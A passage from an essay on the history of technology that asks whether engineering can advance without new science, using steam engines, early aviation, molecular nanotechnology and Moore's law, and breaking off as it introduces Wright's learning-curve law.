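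The Cornish engines saved fuel mainly by using steam at high pressure and letting it expand. Suppose a valve admits steam for only the first quarter of the piston's stroke. The steam already inside keeps pushing as it expands, though with less and less force. If its pressure falls in proportion as its volume grows, and we ignore the pressure on the other side of the piston, the work done compared with filling the whole cylinder is

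¼ × (1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.6.

The engine does 60% of the work with 25% of the steam, so it gets 2.4 times as much work from the same amount of steam. Watt had made a similar calculation in 1782, using Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. But he used steam at such low pressure that he gained little from it. The calculation also leaves out the heat that steam exchanges as it expands, which nobody could account for correctly before thermodynamics.

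Carnot's result, in its modern form, explains why high pressure helps. The greatest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16%. Steam at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure has a temperature of about 142°C, which raises the limit to about 25%. The Cornish engineers found the advantage by experience, without knowing the formula.

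Engineers without a theory couldn't easily persuade others to adopt their designs. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) points out that Lancashire kept Watt's low-pressure engine although people there had heard about the fuel savings in Cornwall. Coal was cheaper in Lancashire, which explains part of this. Still, an engineer with a good theory could have told a Lancashire mill owner what to expect from an engine the owner had never tried.

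### What Newcomen owed to science

The steam engine did owe something to science. Newcomen's engine depended on the weight of the atmosphere, which natural philosophers had established in the middle of the seventeenth century with barometers and air pumps. Denis Papin, who assisted both Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle in such work, described a device in 1690 that used condensing steam to draw a piston down a cylinder. It had no practical use, but Nuvolari regards it as the basic model for later engines. Historians have no firm evidence that Newcomen had read Papin, though by 1712 he could have learned about air pressure in many other ways.

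This knowledge helped in designing engines. A cylinder 36 inches across has a piston area of about 1,018 square inches, and the atmosphere presses on each square inch with a force of about 15 pounds, or about 15,300 pounds in all. Newcomen reckoned that he lost between a quarter and a third of this to friction and the imperfect vacuum, leaving between 10,000 and 11,500 pounds to work the pump. But he could not use the science of air pressure to calculate how much coal the engine would burn.

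Watt also used science. His experiments showed that when he kept the cylinder hot, some of the water he sprayed in boiled and spoiled the vacuum. He knew of the chemist William Cullen's finding that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, and he repeated the experiments to understand the effect better. Engineers did multiply the fuel efficiency of steam engines many times without a correct theory of how heat becomes work, but they had useful theories about other parts of the machine. By the 1770s they could also bore cylinders far more accurately than in Newcomen's day.

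### The Wright brothers and the theory of lift

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. They had used a formula common at the time:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient.

The Wright brothers took the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The number k, named after Smeaton, stands for the pressure of moving air on a flat plate, and engineers usually set it at 0.005. The brothers could not tell from the glider alone which number was wrong.

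The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel about six feet long and tested up to 200 small wing shapes, measuring about 50 carefully. Their balance compared the lift on each model with the force on small flat plates in the same wind, so they could find the lift coefficient without knowing the exact wind speed or k, the air-pressure coefficient in the lift equation. Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the shape he had tested. The larger error was in k, which they put at about 0.0033, so the usual value had overstated lift by about 50%. Their next glider had longer, narrower wings and flew much as they had calculated. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

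The theory of lift arrived at almost the same time. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Zhukovsky in 1906 found that the lift on each metre of a long wing is

L = ρ × V × Γ,

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed of flight and Γ is the circulation, a measure of how much faster air flows over the wing than under it. Suppose a wing two metres from front to back moves at 10 metres a second, with air passing at 11 metres a second above it and 9 below. The circulation is about 2 × (11 − 9) = 4, and since a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, each metre of wing gets 1.2 × 10 × 4 = 48 newtons of lift. The formula doesn't give the circulation by itself, but Kutta and Zhukovsky also worked out how to derive it from the shape of certain wings.

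The Wrights knew nothing of this. They had noticed in their tunnel that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones, but they could not calculate the advantage for a wing they had not tested. Ludwig Prandtl could by 1919. In his theory, the drag that comes from producing lift has a coefficient of at least

(lift coefficient)² ÷ (π × aspect ratio),

where the aspect ratio of a rectangular wing is its span divided by its width. If two wings have the same area and produce the same lift at the same speed, the one with twice the aspect ratio can have half as much of this drag. The Wrights had reliable data, but Prandtl had understanding in the sense used here, because he could predict the effects of untried changes.

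### Testing one feature at a time

A propeller blade is a kind of rotating wing, and the Wrights used their tables to design theirs. But air flows around a propeller in complicated ways, and years later designers still had no theory that predicted a propeller's performance accurately enough. At Stanford University, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested propellers by parameter variation, which means changing a design's features one at a time and recording how it performs. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, later used their work as a case study. He argued, in Nuvolari's summary, that engineers use systematic data to get around the lack of an adequate theory.

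Durand and Lesley first had to decide what to measure. A propeller takes power P from the engine and produces thrust T. On an aeroplane flying at speed V, it does useful work at the rate TV, so its efficiency is TV/P.

They also chose five features of the blades to vary, including width, cross-section and pitch. Pitch is the distance the propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. With three values for the pitch and two for each of the other features, they had 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models to make. They ran the models over a range of wind and rotation speeds and plotted the results. To find the effect of blade width, for example, a designer could compare two propellers that differed only in width. He could then choose a propeller to suit his engine and aeroplane without knowing why it was better.

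In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, Durand and Lesley extended the tests to more shapes and to a propeller with adjustable pitch. Testing every combination is practical only when there are few features. An engineer who wants to try every combination of three values for each of ten features must build 59,049 versions of the machine. Finding the best value of one feature at a time takes less work, but it may miss improvements that require changing two features together.

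The Stanford propellers were small models, which made the tests much cheaper but required some theory. If V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter, a model behaves like the full-size propeller when V/(nD) is the same for both. A nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 132 feet a second, or 90 miles an hour, has a V/(nD) of 132/(20 × 9), or about 0.73. A three-foot model turning at the same rate reaches that value in a wind of only 44 feet a second. To predict the full-size propeller's performance, the engineer multiplies the model's thrust by 3⁴ = 81 and its power by 3⁵ = 243.

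These rules follow from an assumption about which quantities matter, one that leaves out the viscosity of the air and the speed of sound. Someone who does not know which quantities can safely be left out has no good reason to trust a model, however careful the measurements.

Durand and Lesley tested this assumption in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* by comparing five full-size propellers, flown on an aeroplane, with models of the same shapes. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10% higher in flight than in the model tests. The models were good enough for choosing a propeller, but a designer who wanted an exact figure for thrust had to correct the model results. As engines became more powerful and propeller tips approached the speed of sound, the simple rule no longer held and engineers had to take that speed into account.

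A more serious limit of parameter variation is that it covers only the features someone thinks of varying. Smeaton got close to the best engine of Newcomen's design by adjusting its parts, but no such adjustment would have given him a separate condenser, because the design didn't have one. Watt also began with small adjustments, and he learned from them that a hot cylinder saved fuel while a cool one gave a better vacuum. Once he understood that conflict, he could look for a design that avoided it.

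The results of such tests can also help to create a theory. Durand and Lesley collected their propeller data to help designers, but *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used it to examine the physical explanation of how propellers work. It found that, in flight conditions, the speed of the air behind the propeller was linearly related to the speed of the blade tips, with a slope that depended chiefly on the effective width of the blades.

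### Does improvement stop without a theory?

Mokyr has argued that techniques tend to stop improving when they have a narrow epistemic base, meaning that people know little about why they work. In *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth* (2007), he argues that the small improvements that should follow an invention become slower and more expensive, because nobody knows which ideas are hopeless before trying them. He thinks the Industrial Revolution would eventually have stopped without a wider base of knowledge.

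His evidence is mostly historical. The fifteenth century produced the printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron, and each settled into a standard design that people then improved very little. After 1750, by contrast, invention continued and drew increasingly on science. This fits his thesis, but in the same period toolmakers also became more accurate, markets grew and more people made a living from invention, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from knowledge of nature.

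Mokyr also counts tables and lists of regularities as part of the epistemic base. He mentions a table from 1718, six years after Newcomen's engine, that gave the cylinder size needed for a given pumping job. Counting such tables is reasonable because they contain real knowledge of nature, but it makes his thesis harder to test. The Cornish engines improved for decades without an explanation. Mokyr would expect this if Lean's reports widened the epistemic base, but not if only explanations count.

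British builders' tables and rules worked well for engines similar to those they already had, but without an explanation behind them, they were much less useful for very different engines. In 1728 Mårten Triewald, who had built several Newcomen engines in England, put up one at a Swedish mine with a 36-inch cylinder, a size hardly anyone had tried. Its parts were badly proportioned to each other and it kept breaking down, so the owners dismantled it in 1734. British builders reached larger sizes by small steps, adjusting the other parts as they went.

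A technique may stop improving because its makers lack a theory, have run out of money or have little left to gain. The rapid rise in the duty of Cornish engines ended at about the time of Pole's book, which fits Mokyr's argument. Nuvolari dates the rise from 1811 to 1846 and says that diminishing returns followed. But the Cornish engine did not start improving quickly again after thermodynamics became available in 1850. Cornish copper mining also declined after the 1850s, so the mines had less reason to build new engines. And fuel efficiency has a ceiling, since no engine can get more work out of coal than the energy the coal contains.

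Theory proved more useful for inventing other engines. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) says that the theory of heat could point engineers in the most fruitful direction. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's work in the 1890s and looked for an engine that would come closer to the theoretical limit. He had to abandon much of his original plan and test extensively, but by 1897 his engine turned about 26% of the energy in its fuel into work. The best Cornish engines reached 15% by Nuvolari's rough conversion, and the heavier Cornish bushel makes that figure too high.

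Aviation is a poor test of Mokyr's thesis because its theory came so quickly. Aeroplanes improved enormously between 1903 and 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Most designers outside Germany made little use of the circulation theory in those years, and much of the progress came from more powerful engines. By the 1920s designers everywhere could learn Prandtl's theory, so nobody found out how long they could have kept improving aeroplanes without it.

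So Mokyr is probably right that ignorance makes improvement slower and more expensive, and judging by the steam engine, it especially hinders the search for new designs. His stronger claim, that improvement eventually stops without a wider base of knowledge, is plausible, but neither case proves it. Engineers improved the steam engine for well over a century before Clausius, and it isn't clear that the lack of his theory ever stopped them.

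### Planning within known physics

People sometimes defend ambitious technological forecasts in a different way. They say that engineers already have the science they need, and only have to work out and build the design. This is not a claim about outrunning science, because the theory comes first. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a formula for the speed that a rocket can reach:

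change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

If reaching orbit requires 9 kilometres a second and the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must start with e³, or about 20, times its final mass. About 95% of the starting mass must therefore be propellant, which is very demanding but breaks no law of physics. Engineers put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, with no new theory of motion.

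The engineer Eric Drexler used the term exploratory engineering for the study of machines that the known laws of physics allow but that nobody yet has the tools to build. Because the designer can't test anything, he chooses simple parts and allows wide margins for error. If he knows a material's strength only to within a factor of two, he can make the part four times as strong as he thinks necessary. He aims to show that some machine of a certain kind would work, even if a later engineer would build it quite differently.

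Drexler applied the method to nanotechnology, first in a 1981 paper and then in the books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*. The physicist Richard Jones's blog post *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology* describes Drexler's central idea as applying the principles of mechanical engineering to molecules. Drexler imagined gears, bearings and robot arms a few nanometres across, made mostly of stiff materials like diamond, that would assemble products atom by atom. These machines matter to arguments about the singularity because Kurzweil expects nanobots to scan the brain from inside.

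At this scale, heat makes every part shake. A part with stiffness s typically moves by about √(kT/s), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre moves about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in diamond, so it could easily put an atom in the wrong place. At 10 newtons per metre the movement is only 0.02 nanometres, so Drexler could deal with this problem by making the parts stiff enough.

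In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, part of IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity, Jones (2008) doubted that shrinking ordinary machinery was a sensible plan. Small objects have a large surface area relative to their volume, so they stick together and friction can waste a lot of energy. Atoms on the surface of a tiny gear may rearrange and spoil its shape. A machine that needs a clean vacuum would also have to take in raw materials without letting anything else in, which is especially difficult inside a human body.

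Living cells contain many molecular machines that deal with the same conditions differently. Their parts are soft, and they use the constant shaking to move and the stickiness to assemble themselves. Jones expected useful medical nanobots to resemble these machines and to be "more bio than bot". In *The future of nanotechnology*, he still thought that radical nanotechnology could bring great benefits and that the question was how best to achieve it.

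Drexler and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. A commenter on *the hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed out that Drexler's first paper proposed starting with protein engineering, and that *Nanosystems* was mainly meant to show that machines beyond those found in biology are feasible. Critics can accept that Drexler's machines break no physical law and still doubt that anyone will find a practical way to build them.

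Most of what people have built since then resembles biology. In 2003 David Baker's group made a protein with a shape not known in nature, 17 years before AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of natural proteins. This supports Drexler's 1981 point that engineers don't have to predict how every protein folds, because they can design ones that fold predictably. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded long strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and in 2022 a group in Munich reported a rotary motor made of DNA. An alternating electric field drives the motor, which uses the random shaking of molecules to turn in one direction, much as Jones would have recommended.

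Researchers have made some progress with harder materials too. In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom, placed in silicon with the tip of a scanning microscope. But this is far from a machine that can build other machines, and nobody has published a working version of Drexler's diamond gears or assemblers.

Drexler may still be right that such machines are possible, but engineers would have to do more science to build them. The equations that govern atoms are well established, but nobody can solve them exactly for a large machine, so researchers have to use experiments and approximate calculations to find out how particular surfaces behave. Wide safety margins protect a design against errors in quantities the designer has considered, but not against effects he has left out. The designer of a molecular factory has to know much more than Tsiolkovsky, who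 could predict a rocket's speed from two masses and the speed of its exhaust.

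## Moore's law and the science it used

Chip makers had an easier task than Drexler's molecular engineers, because they could build each new design soon after drawing it and find out what they had overlooked. They have done this for more than sixty years, and most dates for the singularity rest on the resulting trend. If chip makers kept improving their designs without new science, the trend is good evidence that technology can advance while the theory behind it doesn't, but if they needed new science throughout, it mainly shows that science and technology can advance together.

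### Where Moore's doublings came from

Moore started from the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the packaging cost over more of them, but also makes a fault more likely. If each component has a 99.9% chance of working, a chip with 50 components works 95% of the time, and one with 1,000 works only 37% of the time. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and expected it to double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn the trend line for this projection through five data points.

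Moore thought that chip makers could reduce the faults through engineering alone, without fundamental research, since no law of nature prevented it. He also noticed that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth in components per chip since 1959 had come from. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into each unit of area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but the actual increase was about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in designing circuits and devices. Of the 16 doublings in 16 years, about 4.3 came from area, 5 from finer lines and 6.6 from cleverness.

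Moore believed that cleverness could raise the component count by perhaps another factor of four. Without it, larger chips and finer lines would double the count about every 21 months, and he suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This was a better kind of forecast than his first because he gave a reason for the change in slope instead of extending a line.

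### Dennard's rules

The transistors on most chips have a gate and a silicon channel, with a thin insulator between them. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the channel. Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM set up a small group in 1970 to take advantage of likely advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The group wanted to know how a transistor would behave if it were much smaller.

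Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, answered that if every length and voltage in a transistor shrinks by the same factor, the transistor improves in almost every way. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the rules for a typical generation, in which lengths shrink to about 0.7 times what they were. The table applies these rules to an imaginary chip.

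| Quantity | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | × 0.7 | 500 nanometres | 350 nanometres |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | 3.3 volts | 2.3 volts |
| Transistors in the same area | ÷ 0.7² | 10 million | 20 million |
| Clock speed | ÷ 0.7 | 200 MHz | 286 MHz |
| Energy per switch | × 0.7³ | 1 unit | 0.34 units |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | 20 watts | 20 watts |

The last two rows follow from school physics. Each time a transistor switches, it charges a small capacitor, which takes energy proportional to capacitance × voltage². The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so the energy falls to 0.34. The new chip has twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often, so its power is 2 × 1.4 × 0.34, or about 1, times the old chip's, and it does far more work without getting hotter.

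Dennard's group understood the transistor in the strict sense used here, and they tested their predictions on transistors with channels one micrometre long, when the memory chip at the end of Moore's 1975 graph still had lines five micrometres wide. Bohr (2007) wrote in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that the group's scaling rules became a roadmap for the industry. The theory was well ahead of the technology in these years, and the factories spent three decades catching up.

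Chip makers did not follow the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) describes how chip makers held the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with old equipment. Designers also doubled clock speeds in each generation, while shrinking alone would have raised them by a factor of 1.4. Kurzweil claims that a chip with twice as many transistors also runs twice as fast. For a while chips did, but the extra speed produced more heat, and power per unit of area rose 30-fold.

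### Why the rules stopped working

Dennard noted in 1974 that the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, could not shrink forever. Below that voltage a transistor still leaks a little current. The leakage depends on how the threshold compares with kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

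Even in an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts increases the leakage tenfold. If the threshold were 0.4 volts, the next shrink would lower it to 0.28 volts, a drop of 120 millivolts, and every transistor would leak 100 times as much. Early chips leaked too little for this to matter. Horowitz and colleagues report that from the 130-nanometre generation, at the start of the 2000s, supply voltages fell slowly if at all, and power became the main problem in chip design.

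Clock speeds then almost stopped rising. Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004. If speeds had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 every two years, desktop computers would now run at about 170 GHz, but the fastest reach roughly 6 GHz. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules chips would have melted long before they reached today's density. That is true of the decades when the rules held. Afterwards the number of transistors kept doubling for some time, because designers stopped raising the clock speed, put several processors on each chip and switched off idle parts.

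### New materials and new shapes

Bohr, who worked on transistors at Intel, accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough. In a passage that Rambus quotes, he trusted the industry's inventiveness and listed strained silicon, new insulators, metal gates and transistors with several gates. The table lists these with the other main changes since the late 1990s.

| Change | In production from | What engineers already knew | What they had to find out |
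|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | 1998 | Copper conducts better than aluminium | Materials research: how to keep copper out of the silicon and fill narrow trenches with it |
| Strained silicon | 2003 | Stretching or squeezing silicon changes how easily current flows (measured in 1954) | Materials research: how to build the strain into each transistor |
| High-k metal gates | 2007 | Electrons tunnel through very thin insulators | Extensive materials research: which insulator and metals work together |
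| Fin-shaped transistors | 2011 | A gate on three sides controls the channel better (built in 1989) | Mostly manufacturing |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2019 | Shorter wavelengths print finer lines | Extensive research on mirrors, materials and hot tin plasma |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 2022 | A gate on every side is better still (built in the late 1980s) | Mostly manufacturing, with some materials research |

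None of these changes needed a new law of physics, and laboratories had built several of the devices twenty or thirty years before factories could. But the last column contains a great deal of science, including the science behind the high-k gate.

The gate controls the channel through the capacitance of its insulator, which is proportional to k/t, where t is the thickness and k is a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. Engineers had increased the capacitance by thinning the layer, but at about 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, electrons leaked through it. Thompson, Packan and Bohr had calculated this limit in *MOS Scaling* before the turn of the century and called for an insulator with a higher k. Hafnium oxide has a k of about 20, so a layer 3 nanometres thick has the same capacitance as 3 × 3.9/20 ≈ 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide but leaks far less.

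Engineers knew from theory which property to look for, but they couldn't use it to predict what else would go wrong. Hafnium compounds worked badly with the silicon gates then in use, slowing the current and upsetting the threshold voltage. Researchers spent years finding out why and choosing metals to replace the silicon in the gates.

Copper is a small case of a technique that came before its theory. IBM's chemists found that certain additives made copper fill a trench from the bottom up instead of closing over the top and leaving a hole. IBM was already making chips this way when other researchers worked out the explanation that most specialists now accept.

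Extreme ultraviolet lithography took the longest. The narrowest line a lens can print is roughly 0.3 × wavelength ÷ aperture, where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The older machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. The new ones use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, which gives about 12. Almost everything absorbs 13.5-nanometre light, including glass and air, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors that each reflect about 70% of it. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left. To make enough light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A Japanese group reported the first images in 1986, and phones first contained chips made this way 33 years later.

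Moore's law suggests only that an exponential trend can last for decades on one fundamental theory if researchers keep learning more about materials. It is therefore poor evidence that technology can keep improving while its theory stays the same.

### From vacuum tubes to transistors

Kurzweil expects a new paradigm whenever an old one ends. He counts five so far in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could go no smaller and still keep the vacuum, then turned to transistors.

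The dates don't quite fit this account. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built the first transistor in December 1947, when vacuum tubes still had years of improvement ahead. Its managers wanted something more reliable for telephone exchanges, so there was the kind of pressure Kurzweil describes, but pressure alone had not been enough before. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1925, and there is no good evidence that he ever got one to work.

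In between, physicists had worked out the quantum theory of solids. An electron in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, and in silicon a gap separates the energies of bound electrons from those of electrons that are free to move. In 1931 Alan Wilson used this to explain why some materials conduct a little, and why traces of impurity change their conductivity so much. Engineers needed this knowledge to design transistors reliably. A cubic centimetre of pure silicon, for example, has about 10¹⁰ free electrons at room temperature. If one atom in a million is phosphorus, each phosphorus atom contributes a free electron, and the total rises to about 5 × 10¹⁶, five million times as many.

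William Shockley of Bell Laboratories tried and failed to build an amplifier from the theory in 1945. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the silicon beneath. While he and Walter Brattain were testing this idea, they made the first transistor, which worked in a way they had not planned. Within weeks Shockley had designed a different, more practical transistor on paper, the junction transistor, and his colleagues built it a few years later. It also helped that people had learned to purify germanium and silicon during wartime work on radar.

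The transistor owed a great deal to a science that physicists had developed for reasons unrelated to computing. Without it, skilled experimenters might eventually have found some sort of transistor, as they had found crystal detectors for radio, but they would very likely have taken much longer to get from there to the integrated circuit.

Kurzweil's smooth curve doesn't show how much depended on this. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that nobody knew in advance that transistors would appear. They also find no evidence that the number of gears, relays or vacuum tubes in a machine ever grew exponentially, although Kurzweil could answer that his curve measures computing per dollar.

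The end of Dennard's rules was a fairer test, since it came after Kurzweil had made his claim. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, which partly fulfils his prediction. But processors still consist largely of one layer of silicon transistors. In 2019 the most advanced nanotube processor had about 14,000 transistors, while ordinary silicon chips had billions. Computing per dollar kept rising because engineers found new ways to arrange the old components. Kurzweil's claim holds if that counts as a new paradigm, but by that standard almost any improvement would count.

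Some technologies reach a limit and stay there. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but they fly no faster now than in the 1960s, because flying near the speed of sound takes too much fuel.

### The trend as a target

Moore's law was also a goal for chip makers. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, wafers and design software, which come from different companies, and a company that has its part ready two years early has wasted its money. In the early 1990s the American industry began to publish a roadmap listing the line widths and other figures that everybody should plan for, up to fifteen years ahead. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade. Its tables showed in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see which problems to work on.

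*Moore's law*, Wikipedia's article on the subject, calls the prediction partly self-fulfilling for this reason, and Live Science's *Science history* says it changed at Intel from a casual observation into a motivation. According to Bohr, new generations arrived roughly every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and later every two. The faster pace began around the time of the first roadmaps, but fierce competition between chip makers could also explain it.

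Mollick (2006) was struck by how warmly people praised the law, which someone had called "the only stable ruler" companies had, even though Moore himself had changed the doubling time after ten years. A forecast looks more accurate when its author can revise it and when an entire industry is working to make it true.

Setting a target could not overcome physical limits. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at about 11.5 GHz in 2010, but most of those on sale that year ran below 4 GHz, even though the companies involved had agreed on the goal and had every reason to want it. The roadmap did help the industry use the opportunities that physics allowed. Its last edition came out in 2016, when few manufacturers could still afford to keep up.

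Chipmakers used a shared roadmap to keep up with Moore's law, so the law is also weaker evidence for trends that have no roadmap. Kurzweil extends his own law of accelerating returns to brain scanning and to knowledge itself, where nobody coordinates hundreds of suppliers to meet a target date.

### How many researchers a doubling takes

The rising cost of each generation is the subject of an influential study by four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. As Nintil explains, they grant that progress continues at its usual rate and work out what it costs. Their definition is

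research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at about 35% a year, doubling every two years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the main chip companies' research spending by the pay of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

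The figure of 18 is less precise than it looks. An early draft, whose abstract Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017) reprints, put the increase at more than 75-fold. Guzey and colleagues note that the published paper also contains an estimate of 8, which excludes the companies' research on things other than semiconductors. The OECD points out that the effective number of researchers is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. The number rises when a laboratory buys a more expensive microscope, even if it hires no one.

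Guzey and colleagues object mainly to how the economists count ideas. The economists define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth, but an idea could equally be defined as adding a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so on that definition each researcher had become about 64,000 times *more* productive. The data cannot show which definition is right, because both describe the same curve.

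This is a good objection to the paper's title. It matters much less for forecasts of a singularity, which depend on whether percentage growth continues, however an idea is defined. Guzey and colleagues agree that only the growth rate and the number of researchers matter for this question, so they also dispute the number of researchers. Starting from an eightfold increase, they suppose that half of semiconductor research is unrelated to shrinking transistors, that talented people have left for software, making the average researcher a quarter as productive, and that old companies have become half as efficient. On these assumptions, the increase disappears and doublings even become easier.

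They offer these figures as possibilities and say they find it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. The economists replied by asking whether anyone believes that the world had no more good researchers working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. That seems unlikely. The history of the high-k gate and of extreme ultraviolet light also suggests that each doubling came to need more research, since Moore's generation had no comparable work to do. An 8-fold to 18-fold increase in the research needed seems a reasonable estimate.

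People disagree about the cause. The post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the ideas themselves are to blame, and Guzey and colleagues suspect that the way research is organized may be. *Draft for comment*, another forum post, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that stagnation must follow. Chips support this view up to 2014, because companies hired fast enough to sustain the doublings. This looks a lot like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, offset by more hiring. If effort must double every ten years, however, another forty years of Moore's law would require funding about 15 times as much research as today.

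### Chips in 2026

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, disagreed, according to *Moore's law*. Much of their disagreement was about what to count, since Huang meant performance for a given price and Gelsinger meant the number of transistors Intel could fit into one package.

Transistor density is still rising, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025. (The name is a label, and no part of the transistor is that width.) Moore's law predicts a doubling about every two years, but TSMC says a typical 2-nanometre chip holds about 15% more transistors per unit of area than one made with the version of its 3-nanometre process that entered production about two years earlier.

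The cost per transistor may have stopped falling. At a conference in late 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which it had hardly changed since the 28-nanometre chips of about 2012. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. If those reports are right, the newer wafer costs 50% more but holds only 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30% more. Moore's 1965 paper was about the cheapest way to make a component, and by that standard his law may have ended over a decade ago.

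Companies can still fit more transistors on a chip by making the chip bigger. The 4-trillion-transistor chip of 2024 that Live Science mentions is Cerebras's processor, which is as large as a dinner plate. It has about 87 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than the 98 million on Nvidia's much smaller H100 of 2022. Nvidia's main AI processor had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and Rubin, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is a 22-fold increase in ten years, while Moore's law would give a 32-fold increase. Rubin also consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, each with only 11 times as many transistors as the 2016 chip.

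AI performance has grown much faster. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 million billion operations a second, about 2,400 times the figure for its 2016 chip, but Rubin's operations use 4-bit numbers, while the older chip's used 16-bit ones. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained in 2023 how its processors had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks over ten years. Shorter numbers gave a factor of 16, instructions that do more work at once gave 12.5, and skipping some of the zeros gave 2, while better transistors gave only 2.5.

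This resembles Moore's accounting in 1975, when circuit cleverness had contributed more than finer lines, and it may have a similar limit. Engineers have cut the numbers from 32 bits to 4 and cannot go below 1, so at most two halvings remain. Moore thought circuit cleverness had about that much improvement left.

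## Models of steady improvement with and without new science

Chip designers can count how many more times they can halve the number of bits in a number format, but few technologies have such visible limits. Estimating how long a technology can keep improving, and whether it needs new science to do so, requires a general model of where improvements come from. The oldest models leave science out and relate a product's cost only to how many units people have made or how long they have been making it.

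### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. In symbols, Wright's law is

cost of the Pth unit = C₀ × P^(−w),

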